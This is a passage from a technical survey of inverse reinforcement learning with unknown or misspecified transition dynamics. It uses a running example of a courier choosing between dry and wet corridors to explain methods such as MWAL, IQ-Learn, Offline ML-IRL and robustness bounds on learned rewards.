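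ψ(s′) = P₀(s′) + γ Σ ψ(s) π(a|s) T(s′|s,a), summed over s and a

where P₀ is the distribution of starting states. Without T, the learner cannot solve this equation.

The dynamics also separate immediate reward from future value. In the reward equation of Cao and colleagues,

r(s,a) = ln π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

the demonstrations reveal the policy, but the last term is an expectation over next states.

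Suppose the courier loses 1 by walking the long corridor, an unknown amount x by getting wet in the short one, and another 4 whenever the short corridor is blocked. If it is blocked on a fraction q of trips, the short corridor is worth −x − 4q on average. The 80–20 split implies that the long corridor is worth 1.39 more than the short one, so x + 4q = 2.39. If blockages occur on 10 per cent of trips, x is 1.99, and if they occur on half of trips, x is 0.39. If the building manager then clears the short corridor permanently, the courier takes the long one on 73 per cent of trips in the first case and 35 per cent in the second.

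### What the expert's own trips reveal

The demonstrations contain some information about the dynamics. If two of the courier's 20 short trips met a blockage, the natural estimate of q is 10 per cent, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points. This adds an uncertainty of 0.27 to x, about as much as the courier's choices contribute. The 80 long trips give no information about blockages.

A more consistent expert provides even less evidence, because a courier who takes the short corridor once in 100 trips shows the learner its outcome only once. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, attribute the problem to experts mostly demonstrating desired actions in desired states. To explain why the expert avoids an action, the learner needs to know where that action leads, but the demonstrations rarely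 show this because the expert avoids it.

*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) sketches a cautious way to learn from a record of an expert's behavior. Its algorithm, MWAL, treats learning as a game in which the learner picks a policy and an opponent picks the reward weights that make that policy look worst relative to the expert's. After each round, multiplicative updates shift weight away from features on which the learner already does well. Given enough examples, the resulting policy is at least nearly as good as the expert's and can be substantially better.

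When the dynamics are unknown, MWAL estimates transition probabilities from visit counts, but only for state–action pairs that occur often enough. In its model, all other pairs lead to an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave. As long as nothing in the real environment is worse than this state, a policy does at least as well in reality as in the altered model, apart from errors in the counts. The change barely lowers the expert's estimated value, because the expert seldom used the excluded pairs. With a threshold of 30 visits, the courier's short corridor would lead to the absorbing state. This is tolerable for imitation, but the learner could no longer work out what the courier dislikes about the corridor.

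Bogert and Doshi's mIRL*\T, published in 2015, fills such gaps by assuming that different transitions share components. The probability that an action has its intended effect is the product of the probabilities that its components work. Suppose the short corridor has a card reader and a fire door, and trips through it succeed 90 per cent of the time. Many pairs of probabilities have a product of 0.9, so the method picks the pair with the highest entropy, about 0.95 each. It then predicts a 95 per cent success rate for a third corridor with the same kind of card reader and no fire door, although nobody has seen the courier use that corridor. The prediction can be wrong if the list of components is wrong or if some components fail more often than others. For example, if the fire door causes every failure, the true rate in the third corridor is 100 per cent.

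### Estimating rewards and dynamics together

Counting transitions ignores another source of evidence. The expert's choices depend on what the expert expects to happen, so they carry information about the dynamics as well as the reward. Herman and colleagues use both sources in one likelihood:

Π π(a_t|s_t; θ_R, θ_A) · P(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t; θ_T)

The parameters θ_R describe the reward, θ_A the dynamics the expert believes in, and θ_T the real dynamics. The policy comes from the soft Bellman equations under the expert's beliefs. The method starts from transition counts, solves for the soft values, and computes how a small change in each parameter affects those values. Changing a believed transition probability shifts weight between the values of the possible next states, which also changes the values of earlier states. Gradient ascent then updates all the parameters together.

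Suppose the courier also faces a second junction, where the long and short corridors have the same costs as at the first but a different blockage rate. The courier takes the short corridor on only five of 100 trips. That is too few to estimate the blockage rate by counting, but the odds of 19 to 1 in favour of the long corridor imply that x + 4q₂ = 3.94. With x = 1.99 from the first junction, q₂ is about 49 per cent. The learner can infer this without any record of how the five trips ended, but it must assume that the courier knows the blockage rates and dislikes water equally at both junctions.

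Herman and colleagues tested the method on a grid made from a satellite image, where moves succeeded with probability 0.8 in open terrain and 0.3 in forest. The learner estimated 45 transition parameters and two reward weights. The joint method recovered the dynamics and the policy more accurately than causal entropy IRL with dynamics estimated by counting transitions, and it needed far fewer demonstrations. The reward and dynamics it learned also predicted behaviour better on a second satellite image. The method assumes that the expert knows the true dynamics, which was the case in this test. Herman and colleagues prove that the gradient calculation converges, but this does not guarantee that the search finds the best parameters. Each step also requires solving the decision problem again.

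*A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends joint estimation to high-dimensional problems. It also points out that the learner can improve the fit either by raising the reward of the expert's actions or by changing the modelled dynamics so that those actions lead to better states. Without a prior or some other constraint, the learner cannot distinguish a truly high reward from falsely optimistic dynamics. The same problem arises at the courier's first junction if nobody records the blockages, because every combination of x and q with x + 4q = 2.39 fits equally well.

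### Reweighting someone else's trips

Relative entropy IRL (Boularias, Kober and Peters, 2011) avoids estimating the dynamics by using trajectories from a second policy. It finds the trajectory distribution with the smallest relative entropy to a baseline distribution, subject to matching the expert's feature expectations within a tolerance. The solution multiplies the baseline probability of each trajectory by exp(θ·f_ζ).

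The probability of a trajectory is the product of its transition probabilities and its action probabilities. If the learner samples trajectories from some other policy in the same environment, the transition probabilities are the same under both distributions and cancel. Each sampled trajectory ζᵢ then needs only the weight

wᵢ = exp(θ·fᵢ) · U(ζᵢ) / B(ζᵢ)

where U and B are the products of the action probabilities under the baseline and sampling policies. Apart from a small correction for the tolerance, the gradient is

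gradient = f̃ − Σ wᵢ fᵢ / Σ wᵢ

This is the gradient of maximum entropy IRL with a reweighted average in place of the model's prediction.

Suppose a visitor makes 100 trips through the courier's building, choosing a corridor at random each time. The visitor takes each corridor 50 times and meets five blockages. These trips provide evidence about the short corridor that is mostly missing from the courier's record. To match the courier's 80–20 split, the method must give each long trip four times the weight of a short one, which again yields a difference of 1.39.

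The method also gives blockages a weight of zero, as if the courier did not mind them, because they occurred on 10 per cent of short trips for both the courier and the visitor. But the courier cannot see a blockage from the junction, so a courier who loses 4 at each blockage would still meet them at the same rate. The method treats a chance outcome as though the courier had chosen it. If the corridor were cleared, the method would predict no change from 80 per cent, whereas a courier who loses 4 at each blockage would drop to 73 per cent. Herman and colleagues note that relative entropy IRL inherits this weakness from the original maximum entropy method.

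Access to the real environment or a simulator therefore gives the learner evidence about actions the expert avoids. The sampling policy still has to try every action that matters. If it differs greatly from the expert's, a few trajectories receive most of the weight and the estimate becomes erratic. Guided cost learning reduces this problem by improving the sampling policy during training.

Herman and colleagues tested relative entropy IRL with only expert demonstrations, so they generated the additional trajectories it needs from estimated dynamics. It did worse than causal entropy IRL with the same kind of estimate, but it was designed for situations where outside data is available.

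### Treating the expert's actions as labels

A classifier that predicts the expert's action from the state can be trained without knowing the dynamics. In 2012, Klein, Geist and colleagues used structured classification to turn this idea into an IRL method called SCIRL. With a linear reward, the value of taking action a in state s and then following the expert's policy is w·μ(s,a), where μ(s,a) is the vector of feature expectations after that action. SCIRL uses this value as the classifier's score and trains the classifier to give the expert's action the highest score. The learned weights w are also the reward weights.

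The demonstrations provide μ(s,a) only for the actions the expert took. For other actions, SCIRL needs additional samples of non-optimal actions or a heuristic guess, according to Herman and colleagues. SCIRL also assumes that the expert always takes the same action in a given state, so it does not apply to the courier.

Tossou and Dimitrakakis (2013), in *Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments*, allow for a suboptimal expert by using a Boltzmann policy. Their first method, LRP, gives the reward weights w_R and the value weights w_Q, each with its own features g_R and g_Q. A standard technique, least-squares temporal differences, links the two through the recorded steps:

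w_Q = A⁻¹ Z w_R

with A = Σ g_Q (g_Q − γg_Q′)ᵀ and Z = Σ g_Q g_Rᵀ

The prime marks the features of the next recorded state and action. The learner computes A and Z once and then searches for the w_R that makes the expert's actions most probable. With a flat prior the problem is concave, so the search cannot get stuck at a local optimum.

Their second method, LPO, fits w_Q directly without linking it to the reward, which makes it a classifier of actions. Adding the same number to the values of all actions in a state leaves the predicted choices unchanged. So unless the features rule out such changes, the data do not determine how the level of value differs between states, which is needed to work out the reward.

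Tossou and Dimitrakakis compared the two methods with rivals that knew the dynamics, using between 10 and 10,000 demonstrations. In blackjack, with 201 states and 14 reward features, LRP lost less than every rival, and both methods used much less computing time. On a 32 × 32 grid where moves failed 30 per cent of the time, LPO was slightly ahead with few demonstrations. In noughts and crosses, both methods learned to play perfectly against a perfect opponent. Against a random opponent, they did better than the expert, who played as though the opponent were perfect. All three tests measured quality of play, so they do not show that the learned rewards were correct.

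### Reading the reward off a value function

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, also learn a value function directly, but their objective includes the transitions. For any function Q(s,a), the soft Bellman equations imply a policy proportional to exp Q and a reward

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V(s′)], with V(s) = ln Σ exp Q(s,a)

so a search over Q covers rewards and policies at once. Earlier methods typically alternated between adjusting a reward and training a policy against it, which is often unstable. IQ-Learn instead maximizes a single objective:

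E_expert[ φ( Q(s,a) − γE[V(s′)] ) ] − (1 − γ) E[V(s₀)]

The first term favours a high implied reward for the expert's actions. The second keeps the learner from raising every value. The function φ limits the reward. For example, φ(r) = r − αr² penalizes rewards of large magnitude. For finite sets of states and actions, Garg and colleagues prove that the objective is concave in Q and that its maximum solves the corresponding IRL problem.

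For the courier's single choice, without blockages, the penalty alone sets the level of the rewards, making the courier's average reward zero. It also shrinks the difference between the two corridors' rewards. At α = 0.1, the learned rewards are 0.23 for the dry corridor and −0.93 for the wet one. The difference is 1.17 instead of 1.39, and the predicted share of dry trips is 76 per cent. As α approaches zero, the difference returns to 1.39.

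The learner can train offline, using only the expert's recorded steps, or add steps from its own interaction with the environment. Garg and colleagues report that IQ-Learn beat earlier offline methods with a single demonstration. On Atari games, where it could interact with the environment, it outperformed earlier methods by a factor of three to seven with a third as much interaction. The learned rewards correlated strongly with the true ones.

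Unknown dynamics still limit what the learner can infer about the reward. If the next state is random, a single recorded step gives Q(s,a) − γV(s′) only for the state that happened to follow, so a blocked trip and an open trip imply different rewards for the same decision. The learner needs to average over several outcomes of the same action, and it has no outcomes for actions the expert avoided.

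### Learning from a fixed dataset

In medicine and driving, trial and error can be too dangerous, and a realistic simulator may not exist, but many organisations have records of non-expert behaviour. *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses such records to learn the dynamics and a smaller set of expert demonstrations to learn the reward.

Their method, Offline ML-IRL, first trains several neural networks to predict the next state. It then defines a penalty U(s,a), a negative number that grows in size where the predictions are uncertain. For each candidate reward, the model of the expert is the policy that maximizes

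E[ Σ γᵗ ( r(s_t,a_t;θ) + U(s_t,a_t) + entropy of the policy at s_t ) ]

in the learned model. The penalty discourages the policy from exploiting states where the model may be wrong. To save time, the algorithm improves the policy by one step, simulates one trajectory in the learned model, and compares it with one from the expert:

θ ← θ + step size × (reward gradient along the expert's trajectory − reward gradient along the simulated one)

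For a linear reward, Zeng and colleagues prove that any point where this process settles is within ε of the best achievable likelihood, with probability 1 − δ, given enough recorded transitions. The number required is of order

|Ω| |S_E| / ((1 − γ)² ε²) · ln(|Ω|/δ)

where Ω is the set of state–action pairs the expert visits and S_E is the set of states. The data need to cover each pair in Ω, but not the rest of the environment.

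The guarantee compares the learned reward with the best one under the same estimated model and penalty, so the learned reward may still differ from the expert's true reward. If the courier's short corridor has a penalty of −1 because the data there are sparse, the learner has to raise the corridor's reward by 1 to explain the same 20 trips, and the inferred difference falls from 1.39 to 0.39. This distortion is small when the data cover the expert's actions well, because the penalty is then small.

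Zeng and colleagues tested the method on three simulated robots with 5,000 expert demonstrations. The additional data came from a half-trained policy ("medium"), from the training history of such a policy ("replay"), or from a mixture of half-trained and expert behaviour ("mixed"). Behaviour cloning, which copies actions by classification, and ValueDICE, another imitation method, used only the expert data. The scores are average true rewards:

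| Robot | Expert | Offline ML-IRL, medium | Offline ML-IRL, replay | Offline ML-IRL, mixed | Behaviour cloning | ValueDICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 12,175 | 7,641 | 9,237 | 11,231 | 4,472 | 1,125 |
| Walker2d | 5,384 | 3,989 | 3,995 | 4,201 | 2,329 | 3,191 |
| Hopper | 3,512 | 2,453 | 3,046 | 3,347 | 2,801 | 3,073 |

The scores rise with coverage of the expert's behaviour, as the theory predicts. The method clearly beat the others on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. On Hopper, another method always scored at least slightly higher, and the gap was about 600 points with the medium data. Each result averages six runs, and the Hopper score with the medium data varied by about 700 points between runs. Zeng and colleagues left IQ-Learn out of the comparison because its performance was unstable, which casts some doubt on its reputation for stable training. They also used a reward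 learned with the mixed data to label the replay data, and a policy trained on those labels did about as well as one learned directly from the replay data.

Policies learned offline have also been tested in classrooms. Islam (2026), in *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, trained a policy for a probability tutor on a small set of student demonstrations. The tutor let students choose how to work on each problem and intervened only when the policy favored a different choice. These students scored significantly higher on the test than students whose tutor gave no adaptive guidance. After adjustment for earlier scores, they also scored higher than students whose tutor used a policy trained by ordinary offline reinforcement learning on a much larger dataset. The trial evaluated the policy and could not show whether the method recovered the students' true reward functions,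 which are unknown.

### Confidence intervals for what the reward implies

An offline learner can rarely test its conclusions, so it needs estimates of their uncertainty. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) provides confidence intervals for quantities that depend on the reward, such as how much one policy would earn compared with another. Dynamic discrete choice is economists' name for a closely related problem, in which people choose the best option after random changes in taste that the observer does not see.

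Their method uses ln π(a|s) as the reward, which is the member of the feasible set that makes the soft value of every state zero. It differs from the true reward by potential shaping, so it preserves differences in value between policies. For the courier, always taking the dry corridor earns −0.22 under this reward, and the courier's own mixture earns −0.50. The gap of 0.28 is the same as under the rewards of 0 and −1.39. The comparison is valid only for the original dynamics and discount factor, and the learner still needs transitions to determine where each policy leads. To obtain an actual reward, the learner has to fix a reference, such as a reward of zero for one action in every state.

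Flexible estimates of the policy and the dynamics introduce bias, because methods that smooth the data to reduce noise also move the answer. To estimate the value of a policy π, van der Laan and colleagues therefore add two corrections to the average estimated value of the starting states:

average of d̂ · ( ln π̂(a|s) + γV̂(s′) − Q̂(s,a) ) + average of ρ̂ · ( π(a|s)/π̂(a|s) − 1 )

Here π̂ is the estimate of the expert's policy. The ratio ρ̂ compares how often π would visit a state with how often that state appears in the data, and d̂ does the same for state–action pairs. The first correction uses recorded next states to fix errors in the estimated values, and the second fixes errors in π̂.

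Suppose smoothing has reduced the courier's estimated share of dry trips from 80 to 75 per cent. The uncorrected value of always taking the dry corridor is then ln 0.75, or −0.288, instead of ln 0.8, or −0.223. In the second correction, each dry trip contributes 1/0.75 − 1, or 0.333, and each wet trip contributes −1. The average over the 100 trips is 0.067, so the corrected value is −0.221. The remaining error is about a thirtieth of the original.

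In general, the remaining error depends on products and squares of the separate estimation errors, so it shrinks faster than they do. If the separate estimates converge quickly enough and every action has positive probability in every state in the data, the final estimate is approximately normal and yields standard confidence intervals. The intervals assume that the expert follows the soft Bellman equations with a known discount factor.

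In simulations with 10,000 trajectories and 300 repetitions, the corrections reduced the bias from 0.082 to 0.014 for a fixed policy. For an agent that adapts to a restricted set of actions, the absolute bias fell from 0.064 to 0.009. The nominal 95 per cent intervals contained the true value in 97 per cent of repetitions for the fixed policy and 94 per cent for the adapting agent. With 2,500 trajectories, the correction hardly improved the overall accuracy for the fixed policy, and coverage for the adapting agent was 90 per cent.

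van der Laan and colleagues also reanalysed 731 episodes of illness from a 1987 survey of medical spending in the United States. They asked what would happen if employed people could not visit a doctor during the first three days of an illness. At a discount factor of 0.9, the expected number of visits fell by 0.225 per episode, with an interval from 0.198 to 0.251. The estimated reward rose by 0.383, with an interval from 0.310 to 0.455, so losing an option appeared to make people better off.

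The courier's trips show how this can happen. In the calculation, closing the wet corridor raises the average reward by 0.28, because every wet trip counts as a loss. That is correct if the wet trips were mistakes. If the courier had good reasons for them that the record omits, as the economists' model assumes, closing the corridor lowers the average reward by 0.22. Both interpretations predict the same choices, so the narrow confidence interval cannot show whether closing the corridor would help or harm the courier.

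## Learning a reward with a wrong model of the dynamics

The learner's model of the transition probabilities may differ from the real environment, even if it was estimated carefully. A separate error can occur when the expert has mistaken beliefs about the environment and the learner assumes those beliefs are correct.

Suppose the courier avoids the wet corridor only because of the risk of a fall, and ignore the difference in length. The 80–20 split then implies that the chance of slipping times the cost of a fall is 1.39. A learner who assumes a 10 per cent chance of slipping infers that a fall costs 13.9, and one who assumes 20 per cent infers 6.9. Both reproduce the courier's 100 trips exactly. They disagree once the chance of slipping changes to a new, measured value:

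| New chance of slipping | Dry trips if a fall costs 13.9 | Dry trips if a fall costs 6.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 67% | 59% |
| 10% | 80% | 67% |
| 20% | 94% | 80% |
| 40% | 99.6% | 94% |

If the learners knew only that a new mat halves the risk, they would agree, because each would halve the same 1.39.

Suppose the true cost of a fall is 6.9. If the floor causes a slip on 20 per cent of crossings and the courier knows this, a learner who assumes 10 per cent can correct its estimate of the cost by measuring the floor. But if the real chance is 10 per cent and the courier believes it is 20, measuring the floor leads the learner to the wrong cost. The learner finds 10 per cent, assumes the courier knows this too, and infers a cost of 13.9. If the courier then learns the real risk from a sign, the share of dry trips falls from 80 to 67 per cent, although the learner expected no change. A robot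 that copied the 80 per cent would be more cautious than the courier's preferences justify.

Economists face the same problem when they estimate preferences to predict the effect of a new policy. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Denmark, where taxes on new cars have long been high and varied little. Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and then simulated other tax policies. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel could benefit most citizens, raise revenue and reduce emissions. Such a prediction depends on what owners believe. If owners overestimated the repair costs of old cars, for instance, and economists assumed those beliefs were accurate, the estimated preferences would wrongly include a dislike of old cars.

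### Measuring the error in a learned reward

Skalse and Abate chose their distance between rewards, which runs from 0 for the same ranking of policies to 1 for the opposite ranking, so that a small distance between the true reward R₁ and the learned reward R₂ guarantees a small loss. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected total reward of a policy π under R₁ and R₂. Whenever R₂ rates π₂ at least as highly as π₁, a switch from π₁ to π₂ must satisfy

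J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁,R₂)

for some constant U. They also require the converse, that a large distance imply a large loss for some pair of policies. Any two distances with both properties agree up to constant factors.

Their STARC distances (short for "standardised reward comparison") have both properties. One version starts by replacing each reward with

c(R)(s,a,s′) = E[ R(s,a,S′) − V^π(s) + γV^π(S′) ]

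where π is any fixed policy and S′ is the random next state. This removes differences due to potential shaping or to how the reward is spread over the possible next states. The next step divides the result by its length, because multiplying a reward by a positive number does not change the ranking of policies. Half the Euclidean distance between the two results is then the distance between the rewards.

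With only two corridors, fall penalties of 6.9 and 13.9 are at distance 0, because both make the dry corridor better. Suppose the building also opens a staircase, known to be worse than the dry corridor by 1, and the chance of slipping in the wet corridor is now 10 per cent. If the true penalty is 6.9, the dry corridor, stairs and wet corridor are worth 0, −1 and −0.69. A learner that estimates the penalty at 13.9 values them at 0, −1 and −1.39. If π picks one of the three routes at random, the distance between the two rewards is 0.28. The learner would move a courier from the wet corridor to the stairs, which lowers the true value by 0.31 per trip.

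### Errors that the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate study what a learner infers when the expert doesn't follow the model of behaviour that the learner assumes. A learner that assumes a Boltzmann policy still finds the right optimal policies if the expert takes every action with nonzero probability and takes the best ones most often. It ranks all policies correctly only if the expert's policy is Boltzmann, though the assumed temperature can be wrong. The same holds for maximum causal entropy policies and their equivalent of temperature.

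A wrong temperature is harmless when the learner infers the whole reward from behaviour, because it only multiplies the learned reward by a constant. But if the penalty for the stairs is fixed at 1 in advance, it matters whether the corridors differ in reward by 1.39 or, at half the temperature, by 0.69. Some sensitivity of behaviour to the scale of the reward is also hard to avoid. If behaviour changed smoothly with the reward but ignored its scale, repeatedly halving all rewards would bring them close to zero without changing behaviour, so every agent would have to act as if it had no preferences.

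An expert that follows the maximum causal entropy model may choose a suboptimal action most often, so a learner that assumes the Boltzmann model can infer the wrong optimal action. A learner that assumes an optimal expert has no protection against any error in its model of behaviour.

### Errors in the dynamics and the discount factor

None of the three standard models is robust to an error in the transition probabilities, however small. Skalse and Abate prove that such an error can lead to the wrong optimal policy, and that the learned reward then can't be guaranteed to be less than 0.5 away from the true one. At a distance of 0.5, the angle between the standardised rewards is 60 degrees.

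Suppose the real chance of slipping is 10 per cent and the learner assumes 11. One reward that fits the courier's trips gives 100 for crossing the wet corridor safely and −822 for a fall, which averages −1.39 at 11 per cent. At the real 10 per cent it averages 7.8, so the learner would send everyone through the wet corridor. A learner that assigns a reward only to falls would infer a penalty of 12.6, which averages −1.26 at the real 10 per cent, close to the true −1.39. As with the flooded corridor, the error comes from very large rewards that offset each other.

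Skalse and Abate consider restricting the reward to depend only on the state and action. Their theorem then no longer applies, because the learner cannot shift reward between a safe crossing and a fall. The model is still not robust in general, because in a longer task a wrong transition probability changes the estimated value of future states. The expert's reward must also satisfy the restriction. In the courier's problem, we cannot use a reward attached to the wet corridor as a whole to predict what happens when a mat makes falls less common.

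A wrong discount factor causes a similar problem whenever actions influence the next state. Suppose the long corridor takes two steps, and the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.9 when the courier's is 0.95. The learned reward could include a bonus of 90 for entering the corridor and a penalty of 100 one step later. These cancel at 0.9, so they don't affect the fit, but at 0.95 they add up to −5, which is enough to reverse a preference of 1.39. Researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily, and it can be hard to infer the expert's discount factor from behaviour.

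Small errors in the observed policy can also lead to large errors by this measure. If the dry corridor is better by 0.02, the courier takes it on 50.5 per cent of trips, and if it is worse by 0.02, on 49.5 per cent. These policies are almost the same, yet the rewards are at distance 1. Requiring rewards to have some minimum size does not help, since adding 5 to both corridors makes the reward larger without changing the choice. Choosing the wrong corridor lowers the reward by only 0.02, but the distance counts this as the largest possible error because it measures losses relative to the gap between the best and worst policies.

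These are again worst-case results. A learner with good reason to expect a simple reward, or one with few non-zero values, may do much better. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) in which wrong models of human behaviour caused large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved.

### Training against an opponent

*Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2021) studies a learner that must act under different dynamics from the expert's. Ordinary maximum causal entropy IRL matches the expert's feature expectations, which depend on the dynamics as well as the expert's choices.

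For example, suppose falls are the only feature. On 20 of 100 trips, the courier takes a wet corridor where the chance of slipping is 10 per cent, and so falls twice. In the robot's building, the chance is 20 per cent, so the robot matches those two falls by taking the wet corridor on 10 of 100 trips, which corresponds to a penalty of 11.0 per fall. The courier's real penalty is 13.9, and a courier in the robot's building would take the wet corridor on only 6 of 100 trips.

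Viano and colleagues bound how much performance the learner loses through such a mismatch. The bound grows with the difference between the two sets of transition probabilities and with the size of the largest reward. It is compatible with the negative results of Skalse and Abate because their examples can use rewards of any size.

To reduce the loss, Viano and colleagues train the learner's policy in a game against an opponent that tries to minimise the total reward. At each step, the opponent's action replaces the learner's with a small fixed probability. This has the same effect as training against the worst dynamics in a set around the learner's model. A path along the edge of a wet patch is safe if every step goes as planned, but one step chosen by the opponent puts the robot in the water, so training favours a path further away.

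In tests with finite and continuous state spaces, the method's performance was more stable under mismatched dynamics than that of ordinary maximum causal entropy IRL. The designer has to choose the probability that the opponent intervenes, and setting it too high makes the policy needlessly cautious. The method also gives the learner no way to discover or correct a courier's mistaken beliefs, such as an overestimate of the risk of a fall.

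### Inferring what the expert believes

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, treat apparently poor actions as sensible choices under a mistaken model of the dynamics. Their method first uses demonstrations from tasks with known rewards. Systematic departures from good behaviour on these tasks are evidence of what the expert believes about the dynamics. The known rewards are essential because behaviour alone cannot, in general, separate an agent's goals from its mistakes.

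The learner could set up an exercise in which the courier loses 10 points for each fall and nothing else affects the score. A courier who believes the chance of slipping is 10 per cent expects a difference of 1 point between the corridors and takes the dry one on 73 per cent of trips. A courier who believes it is 20 per cent expects a difference of 2 points and takes the dry one on 88 per cent. If the learner observes 88 per cent, it can infer that the courier believes the chance is 20 per cent, return to the ordinary deliveries and divide 1.39 by 0.2 to get the correct penalty of 6.9 for a fall. This works if the courier behaves at the same temperature in both settings, cares about the points as intended and does not revise the belief during the exercise.

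In tasks with many steps, the method fits a value function to the expert's actions in each training task. It penalises value functions that violate the soft Bellman equations under one set of believed dynamics shared by all the tasks. Using several tasks helps identify the beliefs, because many different beliefs can explain the behaviour in a single task. With an estimate of the beliefs, the learner can infer the reward in a new task or help the person directly by choosing the real action that has the effect the person expected. Reddy and colleagues tested the method in simulation and with 12 people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The method modelled the users' intentions more accurately than methods that assume correct beliefs.

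Tasks with known rewards are not always available. The joint estimate in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Wei and colleagues, relies instead on a prior that the expert's model is fairly accurate. In outline, the learner maximizes

log-likelihood of the expert's actions + λ · log-likelihood of the recorded transitions under the believed dynamics

along with any prior on the reward. A large λ expresses confidence that the expert understands the environment, and a small λ lets the believed dynamics depart further from the record.

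In the slipping example, the prior alone determines the estimated belief, because the courier's choices are compatible with any believed chance of slipping. If 10 of 100 recorded crossings ended in a slip, any positive λ gives a belief of 10 per cent and a cost of 13.9, even if the courier believes 20 per cent. In a larger problem, several choices can depend on the same belief. They may then move the estimate away from the recorded frequency, and λ determines how far.

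A strong prior, which treats the expert's model as highly accurate, keeps the believed dynamics close to the recorded ones where data exist but barely constrains them elsewhere. The learner can then improve the fit by assuming that actions the expert avoided lead to bad states. The resulting policy avoids situations that the data don't cover, much as it would after training against an opponent. On simulated robots, Wei and colleagues found that policies learned with a strong prior were robust, and that their algorithms outperformed earlier offline IRL methods. Policies can perform well in this way even if the inferred beliefs don't match the expert's.

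### Comparisons with inexact dynamics

Rewards can also be learned from comparisons, where an assessor looks at two recorded trajectories and says which is better. A wrong model of the dynamics can distort these rewards too if the recordings hide part of the state, because the learner then needs the model to fill it in. If the recordings show every fall, the learner doesn't need to know the chance of slipping. Unlike with demonstrations, it also doesn't have to assume that whoever produced the trajectories acted well.

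Suppose a log records only when the courier arrived, and an assessor prefers a punctual trip to a late one in 80 per cent of comparisons, which corresponds to log-odds of 1.39. If only falls matter and half of late arrivals involve one, the inferred penalty for a fall is 1.39/0.5, or 2.8. A learner that wrongly assumes a quarter of late arrivals involve a fall infers a penalty of 5.5. More comparisons would measure the 80 per cent more precisely but would not correct the penalty.

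*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) derives error bounds for this problem in a POMDP. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log odds of preferring one trajectory to another equal the difference in their total rewards. As in Choi and Kim's method, the learner reconstructs the beliefs and averages the reward features over them. An error in the dynamics model affects every belief update, so the first question is whether the errors in the beliefs accumulate.

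They prove that the expected belief error after t steps is at most

(1 − αᵗ)/(1 − α) · B(δ_w + ½(3 − 2κ_Φ)δ_θ), with α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ)

provided that α is below 1. The numbers δ_θ and δ_w are the errors in the parameters of the transition and observation models, and B limits the size of those models' features. The number κ_P is the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions that the same action produces from two different states, and κ_Φ is the smallest overlap between the distributions of readings in two states. An overlap of 1 means identical distributions and 0 means no shared outcomes.

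With a transition overlap of 0.75 and an observation overlap of two thirds, α is 0.5, and the bound is at most twice the error that a single step can add. High overlap makes the influence of past beliefs fade. If some action leads from two states to entirely different places, the transition overlap κ_P is 0 and α is at least 1, so the guarantee does not apply to environments that are close to deterministic.

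The error in the reward weights, measured in a norm that depends on the features, is then at most of order

√d/(ρ√N) + T B_r ε_b/√ζ + r_μ√ζ

up to logarithmic factors. Here N is the number of comparisons, d the number of reward features, T the length of a trajectory and ε_b the average belief error. B_r and r_μ limit the size of the features and weights, and ρ measures how sensitive the assessor's choices are to the reward. The proof chooses ζ roughly in proportion to ε_b, so the last two terms shrink with the square root of the belief error. More comparisons reduce only the first term. To halve the other two, the learner has to cut the belief error to about a quarter.

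Zolnouri and Cayci tested each stage separately in simulation. With 20 hidden states and 25 steps, the belief error rose and then levelled off, at a higher value when α was larger. They learned the dynamics with a form of EM that starts near the true parameters. They tested this on five models selected because they met the method's conditions, with 80,000 trajectories of 200 steps each. After 20 iterations, the median error had fallen to 42 per cent of its starting value.

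For the reward stage, they set the belief error in advance to values between 0.05 and 0.30 and used 10 to 50,000 comparisons of ten-step trajectories. The error in the weights fell as the number of comparisons increased, and was generally larger when the belief error was larger.

The measured errors stayed below the theoretical bound, but this is weak support for it. The limits on the features and weights in this experiment already keep the error below 4, while the last two terms of the full bound, including its constants, add up to about 8 at a belief error of 0.05. Longer trajectories loosen the bound because ρ shrinks exponentially with their length. With the same limits, ρ falls from about 0.1 at ten steps to less than 0.00005 at fifty.

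## Demonstrations driven by several reward functions

A set of demonstrations may come from several people who want different things, or from one person whose aim changes during the day. The learner has to find the reward functions, which the literature calls intentions, and decide which one produced each piece of behaviour. Engineers who track moving objects call this matching of observations to sources data association. The learner could run ordinary IRL on each group if it had the labels, or label each demonstration with the reward function that makes it most probable if it had the reward functions, but it starts with neither.

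### One averaged reward for a mixed population

Ten couriers make ten trips each. Eight always take the dry corridor and two always take the wet one, so the pooled record again contains 80 dry trips and 20 wet ones. A learner that fits one reward function infers a reward difference of 1.39 in favour of the dry corridor and predicts that each courier will take it on 80 per cent of trips, but none of them does. A learner that keeps only rewards under which every courier acts optimally also misses the difference between the couriers. It can keep only rewards that value the two corridors equally, because the eight couriers' choices rule out any reward that favours the wet corridor and the other two couriers' choices rule out any that favours the dry one.

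The averaged reward also gives bad predictions when conditions change. Suppose the building manager starts paying a bonus for using the wet corridor, worth 1.39 to every courier. The averaged reward predicts that trips will split 50–50. But if the eight couriers value the dry corridor at 5 more than the wet one, and the other two value it at 5 less, the dry corridor keeps 78 per cent of the trips, because the bonus is too small to change many choices.

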